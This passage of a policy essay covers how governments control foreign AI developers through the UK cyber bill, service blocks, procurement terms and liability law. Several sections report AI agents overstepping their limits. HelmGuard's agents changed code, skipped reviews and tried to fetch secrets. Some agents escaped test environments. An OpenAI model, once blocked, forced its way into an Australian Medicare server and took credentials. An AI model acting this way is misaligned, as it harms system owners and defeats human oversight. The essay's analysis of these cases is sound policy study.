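The UK government is trying to get this information through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025. The Bill updates the 2018 regulations, which cover energy, transport, water, health and some digital services. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill will also cover data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers". The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says the Bill is meant to protect services such as electricity,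 safe water and the NHS. An AI failure at a law firm or a clothes shop would therefore usually be outside its scope.

A developer abroad could become a critical supplier through one of its customers. Suppose an electricity company uses a foreign model to help run its network. If the energy regulator thought that a failure at the developer could seriously disrupt the country, it could designate the developer as critical. It would first have to consult and assess the likely impact, as techUK explains. Once designated, the developer would have legal duties in Britain even if it had no office there. Data-centre operators based abroad also have duties for any large enough facility whose service they deliver in the UK, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

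*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that the developer of an open-weight model could also count as a critical supplier if an energy company built on its model. This is doubtful, because the Bill as introduced applied only to companies that supply an essential service directly, and a Chinese laboratory has no contract with a British company that downloads its weights. Even if the law did apply, the laboratory might have no British sales to lose.

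The Bill didn't originally single out AI. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, resisted amendments in February 2026 that would have done so, telling a committee that the reporting rules named no specific risk factors. By August, Baroness Kidron had proposed an amendment to find out whether the Bill's digital services included language models and chatbots, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Many people think that incident is why the House of Lords added AI agents to the Bill, according to Miller's *Cyber security*.

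On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that he would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government was particularly concerned about autonomous systems that evade human oversight, and promised to look at how companies could report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, complained that the plan contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also feared that only the operators of essential services, as the victims, would have to report incidents.

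A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would consult industry and set the details later in secondary legislation, which Parliament usually examines less closely than a bill.

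The clause's critics disagree about how much power it gives ministers. Smith, who thinks it goes too far, writes that ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models. Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors AI agents, thinks it is too weak and describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. These accounts are compatible if ministers could order inspections and tests only to investigate such an incident, which would be a much narrower power than one to require tests of every model before release.

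Smith says ministers could penalise developers that refused to cooperate. The Bill as introduced allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches. Collecting such a fine from a developer with no British assets would be as hard as collecting Ofcom's fines from 4chan. But the electricity company is in Britain, and the Bill also lets ministers give orders to regulated companies when national security is at risk. Threatening the developer's contracts with British infrastructure companies could therefore be more useful than a fine.

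Smith's main objection is that the government introduced these powers too late for proper scrutiny. Smith expected 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to examine them. MPs debated the Bill again on 24 November, but that debate gave some support to the complaint. According to Miller, when Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

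Miller also objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had. HelmGuard found its own agents changing colleagues' code and skipping required reviews, often 50 to 100 steps into a task. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. Under the Bill, reporting a near miss like this would be voluntary. Miller sells monitoring and so has an interest in stricter rules, but the water company with the disabled alarm would have the same choice. The government has therefore left open one of the gaps it said in October it would examine.

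Smith also worries that the clause will make developers delay their models in Britain, and cites GovAI's figures, which mostly reflect data protection law. A developer that didn't want the new duties could also stop selling to power stations and hospitals rather than leave the country. This would protect its other British sales, but the operators of essential services might then have to use weaker models, including for cyber defence.

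The clause is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's warning in December that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it made testing compulsory. If Smith is right, his own government has proposed a power to make some developers test. The two positions are consistent only if ministers plan to use the power rarely, or think developers will accept an investigation after an incident more readily than a test before release.

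The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, but the Bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). In early December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described it as upcoming. The Bill would require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government rejected a separate proposal for a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene when a model malfunctions. Even after the Bill becomes law, no one will know exactly what a developer must do until ministers write the secondary legislation.

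### Blocking a service

When people use a foreign chatbot directly, there may be no local deployer to regulate. A government can then try to block the service. Italy's privacy regulator did this to ChatGPT in March 2023 by ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The regulator said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting Italians' personal data to train its models, and that it didn't check users' ages. OpenAI responded by shutting Italian users out.

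ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks later. OpenAI had published clearer information about how it used personal data, added an age check for Italian users and given people across Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Italy's action had therefore led to some changes in other countries too. But OpenAI didn't have to retrain its model or remove the data it had already used, and the age check only asked people to confirm that they were old enough.

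The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of VPNs and other tools for getting around internet blocks. The ban therefore seems to have put more pressure on OpenAI than on experienced users, who soon found other ways to reach the service.

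Italy had less success with DeepSeek. In January 2025 the same regulator asked the Chinese developer what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, which prevented new downloads. But people who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website remained available to many. The order also didn't affect copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models running on other companies' computers.

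DeepSeek has been more cooperative with other regulators than with Italy's privacy regulator. In February 2025 it suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea while the country's privacy regulator examined it. The app returned in April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and let users refuse to have their prompts used for training. Italy's competition regulator closed an investigation in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up. DeepSeek could meet all of these demands without changing how it trained its models, and it may also have wanted by then to keep its foreign users.

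Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. At the time, people were using it to make sexual images of women and children from ordinary photographs. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI. It said the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse, which happens only after somebody has made an image.

Within a week, X said it would stop Grok's account on the platform from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that this would apply to all users. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia followed on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises. This was a bigger concession than the ones Italy won, because X changed its product for users everywhere. But Britain, the EU and California were also investigating or threatening action, so the change can't be credited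 to Indonesia and Malaysia alone. It was also incomplete, as reporters were still able to get sexualised images from Grok in February.

The blocks were easy to get around with a VPN or a change to internet settings, and some people could still use Grok through X, which neither country had blocked. Determined abusers would probably get around the blocks but casual users might give up, so blocking is better at reducing widespread, impulsive misuse than at stopping a few people who have planned an attack.

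A government that can't keep an AI model out of the country can usually still stop banks from using it, because bans are easier to enforce against businesses than against individuals. A teenager who reaches a blocked chatbot through a VPN risks very little, but a bank that secretly sends it customers' records could lose its licence. An inspector could also find evidence in the bank's contracts, payments and computer logs.

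## Government purchasing as a way to set safety terms

A government that buys AI can ask a foreign developer for safety terms that its parliament would struggle to impose. A supplier has agreed to its contract, whereas 4chan never accepted British law and could ignore Ofcom's fines. Because the buyer holds the money, it can withhold a payment or refuse to renew without having to find assets to seize.

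Contracts are easier to enforce abroad than fines. American courts won't collect a foreign regulator's penalty, but they often enforce a foreign judgment for breach of contract. A government and a developer can also agree to settle disputes by arbitration. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with narrow exceptions. A ministry in Nairobi that won an award against a Californian company could collect it in California.

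A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and ministries often buy AI from an IT company that gets the model from a separate developer. As with banks, the IT company must then get matching promises from the developer, or it can't keep its own promises to the ministry.

### The terms a buyer can set

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has drafted detailed clauses in its *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, which is guidance that government departments can select from and adapt. Under one clause, a supplier's own terms have no effect even if an official clicks "I agree" on them. Without a clause like this, the buyer has to accept the developer's standard offer. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, complains that these offers come from volatile young companies that are still experimenting with their prices and the models they sell.

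A buyer can first ask for test evidence. The template requires the supplier to test for bias and for outputs that may harm someone. The department can also run its own trial and withdraw if it is dissatisfied. "Harm to a person" is too vague for a supplier to know which tests to run, so a department worried about misuse would have to name them, for example by asking for the developer's test results on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

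The supplier must also give 90 days' notice before changing the system, including by retraining the model. The department can then repeat its acceptance tests. If the change makes the product unfit for its purpose, the department can demand a plan to fix it and eventually end the contract. But the clause also covers changes that correct errors. In June, Anthropic trained a filter for Fable in less than three weeks. Read literally, the clause would have required 90 days' notice before Anthropic could add that filter to an Australian department's system. A better clause would exempt urgent safety fixes from the notice period.

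A supplier that suspects an "AI incident" or "AI hazard" must tell the department immediately, and must stop the system once it knows of one. The department must also be able to stop the system itself. The word "hazard" should cover near misses like the disabled alarm at the water company, which companies do not have to report under the British Bill. However, requiring a supplier to switch off its product once it knows of a hazard gives it a reason not to investigate its suspicions.

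Logs make it harder to hide a failure. The template requires the system to record its outputs and any events that suggest a risk, and gives the department access to these records throughout the contract. It also has an optional clause for auditing the supplier's records about the system. An audit could, in principle, cover events before the sale, including training, but a frontier developer is unlikely to agree to this for a department buying a few thousand subscriptions.

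Buyers can limit what suppliers do with their data. Japan's contract checklist, part of the guideline described below, advises ministries to forbid suppliers from using officials' prompts for anything except providing the service, and to settle whether suppliers may train models on those prompts.

The last group of terms covers interruptions and the end of the contract. The Australian agency recommends that cloud services work at least 99.5% of the time, and suppliers that miss an agreed target must cut their price. When the contract ends, the supplier returns the department's data and destroys its own copies. These terms offer little protection against an order like the one that shut off Fable in June, because a supplier can't lawfully keep a promise that its own government forbids. Being able to switch models quickly would protect the department better. Leicht recommends that governments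 own the software that connects models to their work, so they can replace one model with another.

### Japan's guideline

Japan has turned similar terms into rules for its own officials. The Digital Agency published version 2.0 of *The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026) in June, and most of it took effect on 1 September. The guideline binds ministries but has no direct legal force over suppliers, so officials have to secure suppliers' cooperation through tenders, contracts and supervision. Systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information are exempt.

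Each Japanese ministry has a chief AI officer, who decides whether a planned use is high-risk. The officer considers whether a mistake could do serious damage, who will use the system, and whether an official will check its output. For example, a system that answers emails counts as high-risk if no one reads the replies before they are sent. Projects that are probably high-risk go to an advisory board, which the country's AI Safety Institute helps to run.

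The official in charge of the purchase then copies requirements from a checklist into the tender. Hamamoto (2026), in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*, counts 33 of them. Twenty are standard, seven apply only in certain cases, and six earn a bidder extra points. Under the standard requirements, a supplier must:

- identify the exact version of the model
- have a procedure for handling incidents
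- restrict output that would help terrorists or criminals
- manage the risks of major model updates
- design the system so that the ministry can move to another supplier.

Suppliers follow the guideline because a bidder that can't meet a standard requirement risks losing the tender. The winning bidder's promises become part of an ordinary contract. Suppliers also have reason to want this business, since about 90% of Japanese government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025, according to MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027*. A supplier can't easily avoid negotiation by offering only its standard terms, because ministries generally may not put confidential information into services bought on those terms.

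Another reason is that the guideline doesn't ask for much. It suggests trying dangerous prompts to check that a system won't help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But as proof, it suggests a document explaining how the safeguard works, which a bidder could write without showing any results. Officials can also drop requirements that seem excessive for a project, and they only have to consider asking for audit rights. The guideline's rules on oversight and incidents cover AI agents, but it sets no purchasing requirements specific to them, even though agents were behind the escapes from test environments in July.

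Its security check also has a gap. Cloud services that handle confidential information should normally come from a government-approved list. Once a cloud company has registered its AI platform, the models on it don't need their own registration. A ministry can therefore learn from the listing that the platform protects its data, but very little about whether the model is safe.

### Evidence and nationality

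So far, most of these conditions concern what a supplier can show about its product. Governments also set conditions based on the supplier's nationality, and Japan does both. Under the guideline, officials are to give start-ups credit when scoring bids, and one of its aims is to grow Japan's AI industry. The Digital Agency has chosen seven Japanese models for a trial with officials. It plans to buy the best ones in fiscal 2027, partly to create steady demand for domestic AI, according to *Japan's Digital Agency Selects 7 Domestic LLMs for Government AI Platform*. Choosing Japanese models doesn't entirely remove foreign dependence, since KDDI and ELYZA built their entry on Meta's Llama.

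Leicht opposes steering government purchases towards national champions. He thinks these companies won't reach the frontier, and officials and businesses forced to use their products will fall behind foreign competitors. He also expects a government that has spent a few hundred million on a champion to keep waiting for results, because admitting failure would be embarrassing. As an example of where this leads, he cites French civil servants who spend the first five minutes of each meeting logging into a poor substitute for Zoom.

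But Leicht also accepts that a weaker model from a close ally would be useful if the United States cut off access, and suggests that European countries could share Mistral as a fallback. Buying at home could also improve safety, but only if the government uses its power to give a domestic developer direct orders, including about training. No contract with OpenAI is likely to allow that.

Evidence conditions avoid most of Leicht's objections, since any company can meet them and the ministry can still buy the best product. They also fit better with the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which generally stops members, including Japan, Australia, the UK and the EU, from favouring their own suppliers in the larger contracts it covers. However, large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than start-ups, and a ministry without specialists may not be able to judge what it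 receives. I still expect most smaller states to get more safety from evidence conditions, with a modest domestic or allied fallback for essential work.

Some exclusions address the risk that a foreign government might order a developer to hand over data or stop the service, which testing a model can't reveal. The Australian template bans products from DeepSeek and from Kaspersky, the Russian cybersecurity company. It also lets a department set conditions on the model's country of origin and owner. In 2026 Australia added the Department of Home Affairs' *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence (FOCI) Model Clause Bank*. Japan's guideline warns that servers abroad fall under local law and that local authorities could seize them. Since June, buyers have had reason to consider the same risks with American suppliers.

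### What one buyer is worth

Even a very large government customer accounts for little of a frontier developer's income. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The full amount would be about 1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which its chief financial officer later said had passed $20 billion that year.

Smaller states have much less to offer. If Japan bought subscriptions for 180,000 officials at $30 a month each, it would pay about $65 million a year, or 0.3% of that revenue. A country with 10,000 officials would pay $3.6 million, or less than 0.02%. These rough estimates leave out schools, hospitals and automated systems, which could eventually use far more AI than officials do. OpenAI's revenue has grown since then, so each buyer's share would now be smaller.

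Governments can gain bargaining power by buying together. As an invented example, suppose ten states would each bring a developer $3 million a year in profit, and they want test reports and incident notices that cost $12 million a year to prepare, no matter how many states receive them.

| What happens | Developer's profit, $ million a year |
|---|---|
| One state buys with the safety terms | −9 |
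| Ten states buy with the same safety terms | 18 |
| Ten states buy, each with different safety terms | −90 |
| Ten states give up and buy without safety terms | 30 |

The developer would turn down one state's terms but could profitably accept those of ten states that all wanted the same documents. It would earn even more if it refused and the states bought the product anyway. If no rival will accept the terms, the developer would gain by agreeing only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the states would otherwise refuse to buy. At exactly 40%, refusing would earn an average of $18 million, the same as accepting. The states therefore need a firm promise not to make separate deals. A rival willing to accept the terms would help them even more.

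The EU did something similar with covid vaccines in 2020, when its members let the European Commission negotiate for all of them and promised not to bargain separately with the same manufacturers. When AstraZeneca fell far behind on deliveries, the Commission sued in Brussels. In June 2021 the court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose. The Commission had wanted many more, but AstraZeneca had promised only its "best reasonable efforts". Buyers of AI would have the same trouble with a promise to make reasonable efforts on safety.

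No comparable group buys frontier AI yet, but governments already borrow each other's terms. Australia's drafters considered the EU's model clauses, according to AGS's *Legal update no. 327*. Japan presented its guideline to the G7 in May as a model for other countries, according to SamSearch's *Japan Sets New Standards for Secure AI Procurement at G7 Meeting* (2026). Governments could reasonably start by agreeing on one test report, which they could share while still buying separately.

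### Where a buyer's influence ends

A contract covers the product the government buys. A developer can give officials a separate version with stricter filters and longer logs without changing the public version. Tests of the underlying model are more useful to everyone else, because the public version has the same abilities. But a contract doesn't stop a criminal from using another company's model or an open-weight one.

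Developers can also refuse a government's terms. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, even though it risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million. A smaller state would usually want more restrictions, rather than fewer as the department did, but if Anthropic could refuse a customer that large, it could also refuse a ministry spending $3.6 million.

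The buyer's position also weakens with time. Before the first purchase, a ministry can easily decline a deal. Five years later, its staff may have built their work around one model, so a threat not to renew is no longer believable. Leicht compares the supplier that a dependent buyer could face to a software company that keeps raising prices, an oil cartel that restricts supply, or a Russia that turns off the gas. Using several suppliers helps with the first two, but he thinks no importer can fully escape the third. The best time to negotiate audit rights and exit terms is therefore before officials depend on the product.

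### Trading adoption for access

Some governments make broader agreements with developers, offering to adopt their products in return for access, investment or information. The UK signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. The OpenAI memorandum covers possible uses of AI in public services, possible investment in British data centres, and sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute (a later section discusses the institute's testing agreements). Neither memorandum is legally binding, so the UK doesn't have to buy anything and can't sue if a developer stops sharing information.

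Leicht wants governments to negotiate stronger deals. His proposed framework agreements would secure AI services for the government and set guarantees for private companies that buy from the same developer. He sees OpenAI's Stargate projects with individual countries as a starting point, but says most are too limited to supply a whole economy. He also praises the Tech Prosperity Deal between the UK and the United States, but that deal was a non-binding memorandum and much of it has stalled. The United States suspended work on it in December 2025 during a wider trade dispute.

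These agreements can still be useful, because officials and developers get to know each other and a company may not want to break a public promise. But the government may adopt the technology while the safety promises remain voluntary, which would leave it more dependent on the developer and no better protected. It can avoid this by putting the promises into the purchase contracts that follow, with a right to stop paying if the developer breaks them.

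## Liability for harm done by foreign models

A ministry can write safety terms into its contracts, but most people an AI system might injure have no contract to rely on. Liability law lets them sue for compensation. The victim decides whether to bring the case, so it can go ahead even if the government has no AI regulator or fears American retaliation. A developer that expects to pay damages also has a reason to prevent the harm.

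Liability leaves the choice of precaution to the developer. Foreign regulators have trouble ordering a company to train its model differently, but a court can award damages without giving that order. The developer can then work out whether better training data, a stricter filter or a later release is the cheapest way to avoid further claims.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. About a month later OpenAI introduced parental controls for users around the world. Regulators and journalists were also pressing the company, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuit alone.

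### When care pays

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. A company deciding what to spend on precautions can also consider the chance that it won't have to pay for the harm it causes.

Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *ΔH* the resulting fall in expected harm, and *q* the chance that the company has to pay when harm occurs. The precaution saves the company money only if

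*C* < *q* × *ΔH*

A victim has to get through several stages to be paid, and the chance of being paid, *q*, is the product of the chances of getting through each one. For illustration, suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and prevents $10 million of expected harm. Society gains from it, but the developer profits from it only if *q* is above 20%.

| | Victim in the developer's country | Victim abroad |
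|---|---|---|
| Victim sues | 50% | 50% |
| Court accepts the case | 100% | 80% |
| Victim proves it | 50% | 50% |
| Victim collects the money | 95% | 50% |
| Chance of having to pay (*q*) | 24% | 10% |
| Damages the safeguard saves, $ million | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The developer would pay for the safeguard if the victims were in its own country, but not if they were abroad. The table overstates what foreign victims would recover, since many of them would give up before suing.

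A safeguard built into a model protects people everywhere, so a developer deciding whether to add one can count the damages it would avoid paying in every country. People in Kenya or Peru therefore benefit from American lawsuits even if they never sue anyone. They are worst off when the harm occurs only outside the United States, for example if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili but not in English.

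### Which court and whose law

Courts in many countries will hear a claim against a foreign company if the harm happened locally. In the EU, consumers can also usually sue a foreign business over a contract in their own country's courts if the business directed its sales at that country.

The developer's terms of use may require disputes to go to an American court or to arbitration, but judges don't always enforce these clauses. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hold an Uber driver to a clause that required arbitration in the Netherlands, with $14,500 in upfront fees. A bystander who never used the product hasn't agreed to any terms.

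The court then has to choose which country's law to apply. EU courts generally apply the law of the country where the victim lives if the company marketed the product there. A German resident injured by an American model can therefore normally rely on German law. Australian courts apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, which is harder to identify when a model in one country acts on a computer in another.

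A victim can also sue in the United States, where the developer has its money, which avoids having to collect a judgment across a border. But American judges can dismiss a case they think belongs in another country, and they give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court than to an American's.

### Collecting damages abroad

American courts enforce foreign damages awards much more readily than foreign fines. The state laws that exclude foreign penalties generally require judges to recognise final foreign judgments that award money to a private person. The main exceptions are for unfair courts, fraud, and cases where the foreign court lacked proper jurisdiction over the defendant. If the developer has an office in the country where it is sued, that helps establish jurisdiction over claims arising from the office's business. A developer that has no office there and ignores the case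 has a better chance of resisting the judgment later.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires its members to enforce one another's civil judgments, which is meant to make collecting damages more predictable. It applies between the EU, the UK and a few other countries. A British victim could use it to reach a developer's assets in Ireland. The United States signed it in 2022 but hasn't ratified it, and China hasn't signed, so it doesn't help anyone collect in either developer state.

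Even if both joined, the convention would be a poor fit for AI claims. It excludes privacy cases. For injuries and property damage outside a contract, one of its main routes to enforcement requires that the act directly causing the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. A developer could argue that the relevant act was training the model in California. If that argument succeeded, the victim would need another route, such as showing that the claim arose from a local branch's activities.

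In 1993, residents of the Ecuadorian Amazon sued the oil company Texaco in New York over pollution. Texaco persuaded American judges that the case belonged in Ecuador, where the residents sued again and won a judgment, eventually $9.5 billion, against Chevron, which had bought Texaco. But Chevron had almost nothing left in Ecuador to seize. In 2014, a New York judge found that the residents' lawyer had obtained the judgment by fraud and bribery, and barred them from profiting from it in the United States. Canadian courts then refused to let the residents collect from Chevron's Canadian subsidiary because it was a separate company.

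Few claims involve fraud on that scale, but the Canadian ruling matters for claims against AI developers. If a European victim wins a judgment against only OpenAI's American company, a court might not let the victim collect from OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has tried to make both proof and collection easier. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products marketed after that date, so neither law covered products marketed on the day itself. Lawmakers corrected this in May.

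The directive imposes strict liability, so the victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Software now counts as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If a business builds a product on someone else's model, the victim can claim from that business, and also from the model's developer if the model was defective.

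Suppose a diabetic in Lyon uses a Californian app, built on a Californian model, to calculate her insulin dose. The app tells her to take ten times the right amount, and she ends up in hospital. She would struggle to explain what went wrong inside the model. But once she shows her claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to hand over relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If they refuse, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that the product broke a safety law meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned.

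The evidence may still be too technical for her to prove her case. The court must then presume that there was a defect, or that the defect caused her injury, if she shows that this is likely. The European Union's explanatory recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of something a claimant shouldn't have to explain. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

An injured person also needs a defendant who can pay. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, if a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable as well. An online marketplace can be liable if it presents the product as its own and doesn't identify a responsible business in the EU within a month. Representatives face greater liability than under the GDPR, but the directive doesn't require them to hold assets or insurance, so a developer could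 appoint a small firm that couldn't pay a large claim.

### Gaps in the directive

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of personal data files. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the old €500 threshold for property claims has gone. A company can't use the directive if an AI agent wrecks its systems, and neither can a person whose only harm is financial loss or a violation of privacy.

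Product liability law may also not cover bad advice, because information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A chatbot's developer could argue that the chatbot's answers are like the newspaper's advice. That argument is weak for an insulin calculator, because the software itself works out the dose, but stronger for a general chatbot that repeats a dangerous home remedy.

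Developers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge. Frontier models often surprise the people who build them, so developers will probably use this defence. The directive weakens it by counting knowledge gained while the product is still under the manufacturer's control. A developer that can update a model therefore can't rely only on what scientists knew on the day of release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for harmful behaviour. Member states can keep existing rules that remove the defence.

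If a criminal exploits a weakness in a defective product, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. But the victim has to show that the product was defective, and a successful jailbreak may not be enough to show that a model was, since no developer can fully prevent jailbreaks.

The directive's coverage of open-weight models is less clear, because it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Alibaba could hardly deny having a commercial purpose, but courts will have to decide whether releasing weights for free is part of its business. A French company that builds an app on those weights is liable for the app either way, and is much easier to sue than Alibaba.

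### Missing national laws

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In late October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described progress as uneven: Germany was well advanced and Spain was at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft five days before the deadline, although the responsible department had said it would be on time. Delay in Ireland matters more than the country's size suggests because American developers have subsidiaries there.

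If a country is late in transposing the directive into national law, a victim can't sue OpenAI under it, because the Court of Justice held in 1994 that an untransposed directive doesn't impose duties on private companies. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. The victim may also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, in which case taxpayers would pay for harm caused by a foreign developer's defective product.

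The 1985 law will continue to cover models that were already on the market, possibly for another decade. These include the frontier models released in November, although a substantial update could bring any of them under the new rules.

Britain may also extend strict product liability to software and AI, as the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed on 8 October. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says the commission expects to report in late 2027, and ministers would then have to decide whether to legislate.

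### The withdrawn directive and Italy's decree

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people and businesses sue over carelessness, including for discrimination and other losses that the product liability rules don't cover. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

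The argument resumed in October 2026. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the European Parliament was split over whether to bring the rules back. A Green member compared AI with ordinary goods: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

Italy has acted alone in giving claimants much of what the Commission had proposed for the whole EU. Its Legislative Decree 160, in force since 30 September, gives people harmed by AI a right to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation, and a direct claim against the responsible company's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

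The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk AI system, or to unlawfully alter such a system, if this endangers life or safety. Companies can be liable too. Mondaq notes that the offence extends to professional users who intentionally omit human oversight. A hospital manager in Milan is therefore a more likely defendant than an engineer in San Francisco.

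The new offence may have little effect at first. It depends on safeguards being mandatory, and the EU has postponed most of its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

### The OpenAI break-in in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

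The model tried to access Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked it, it got the server to run its commands without a password. It read internal files and wrote a test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI's models also got into or probed the systems of three other public bodies, though some of the material they downloaded was already public.

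OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August but told nobody in Australia for another month. On 10 September it sent an email to an inbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia staff read it the next afternoon. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) comes from documents that the government later gave to parliament. In its first email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by late September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

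That correction illustrates a basic weakness of liability. The victim didn't know anything had happened until the company reported it, and then relied on the company to explain how bad it was. If OpenAI hadn't reviewed its old test runs, *q* might have been zero.

Services Australia is the obvious claimant, since it had to investigate the intrusion and repair the portal. It could sue in an Australian court on the grounds that the damage happened in Australia. But Australian judges allow negligence claims for purely financial loss only in limited circumstances, and the agency might have little else to claim for. Patients would have an even weaker case unless investigators found that the model had reached their data.

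The agency could instead sue in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking, including government bodies, claim compensation if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. The agency would then not need a US court to enforce a foreign judgment. But it would have to show that OpenAI accessed the portal intentionally, and OpenAI says its models took actions it did not intend.

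The EU's new product liability rules wouldn't have helped a European agency in the same position. They compensate only individuals, and only for harm from products that have been put on the market, which OpenAI had never done with the experimental model.

Prosecutors face the same problem in proving intention. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, wants Australia to prosecute OpenAI. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie says this would be difficult because an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't hold a guilty intention. The prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI itself had one, even though nobody had directed the agent to act as it did.

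Australian federal law offers one way around this by letting a court infer a company's intention from a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. Prosecutors could point to the missing safeguards and the model's open access to the internet, but that looks more like carelessness than a culture of hacking. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* describes a similar gap in American criminal law and suggests that prosecutors may turn to civil statutes.

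By November the Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime and opened no investigation. The government concentrated on changing the law. In New York on 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up a taskforce and said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach (*Press conference*, 2026).

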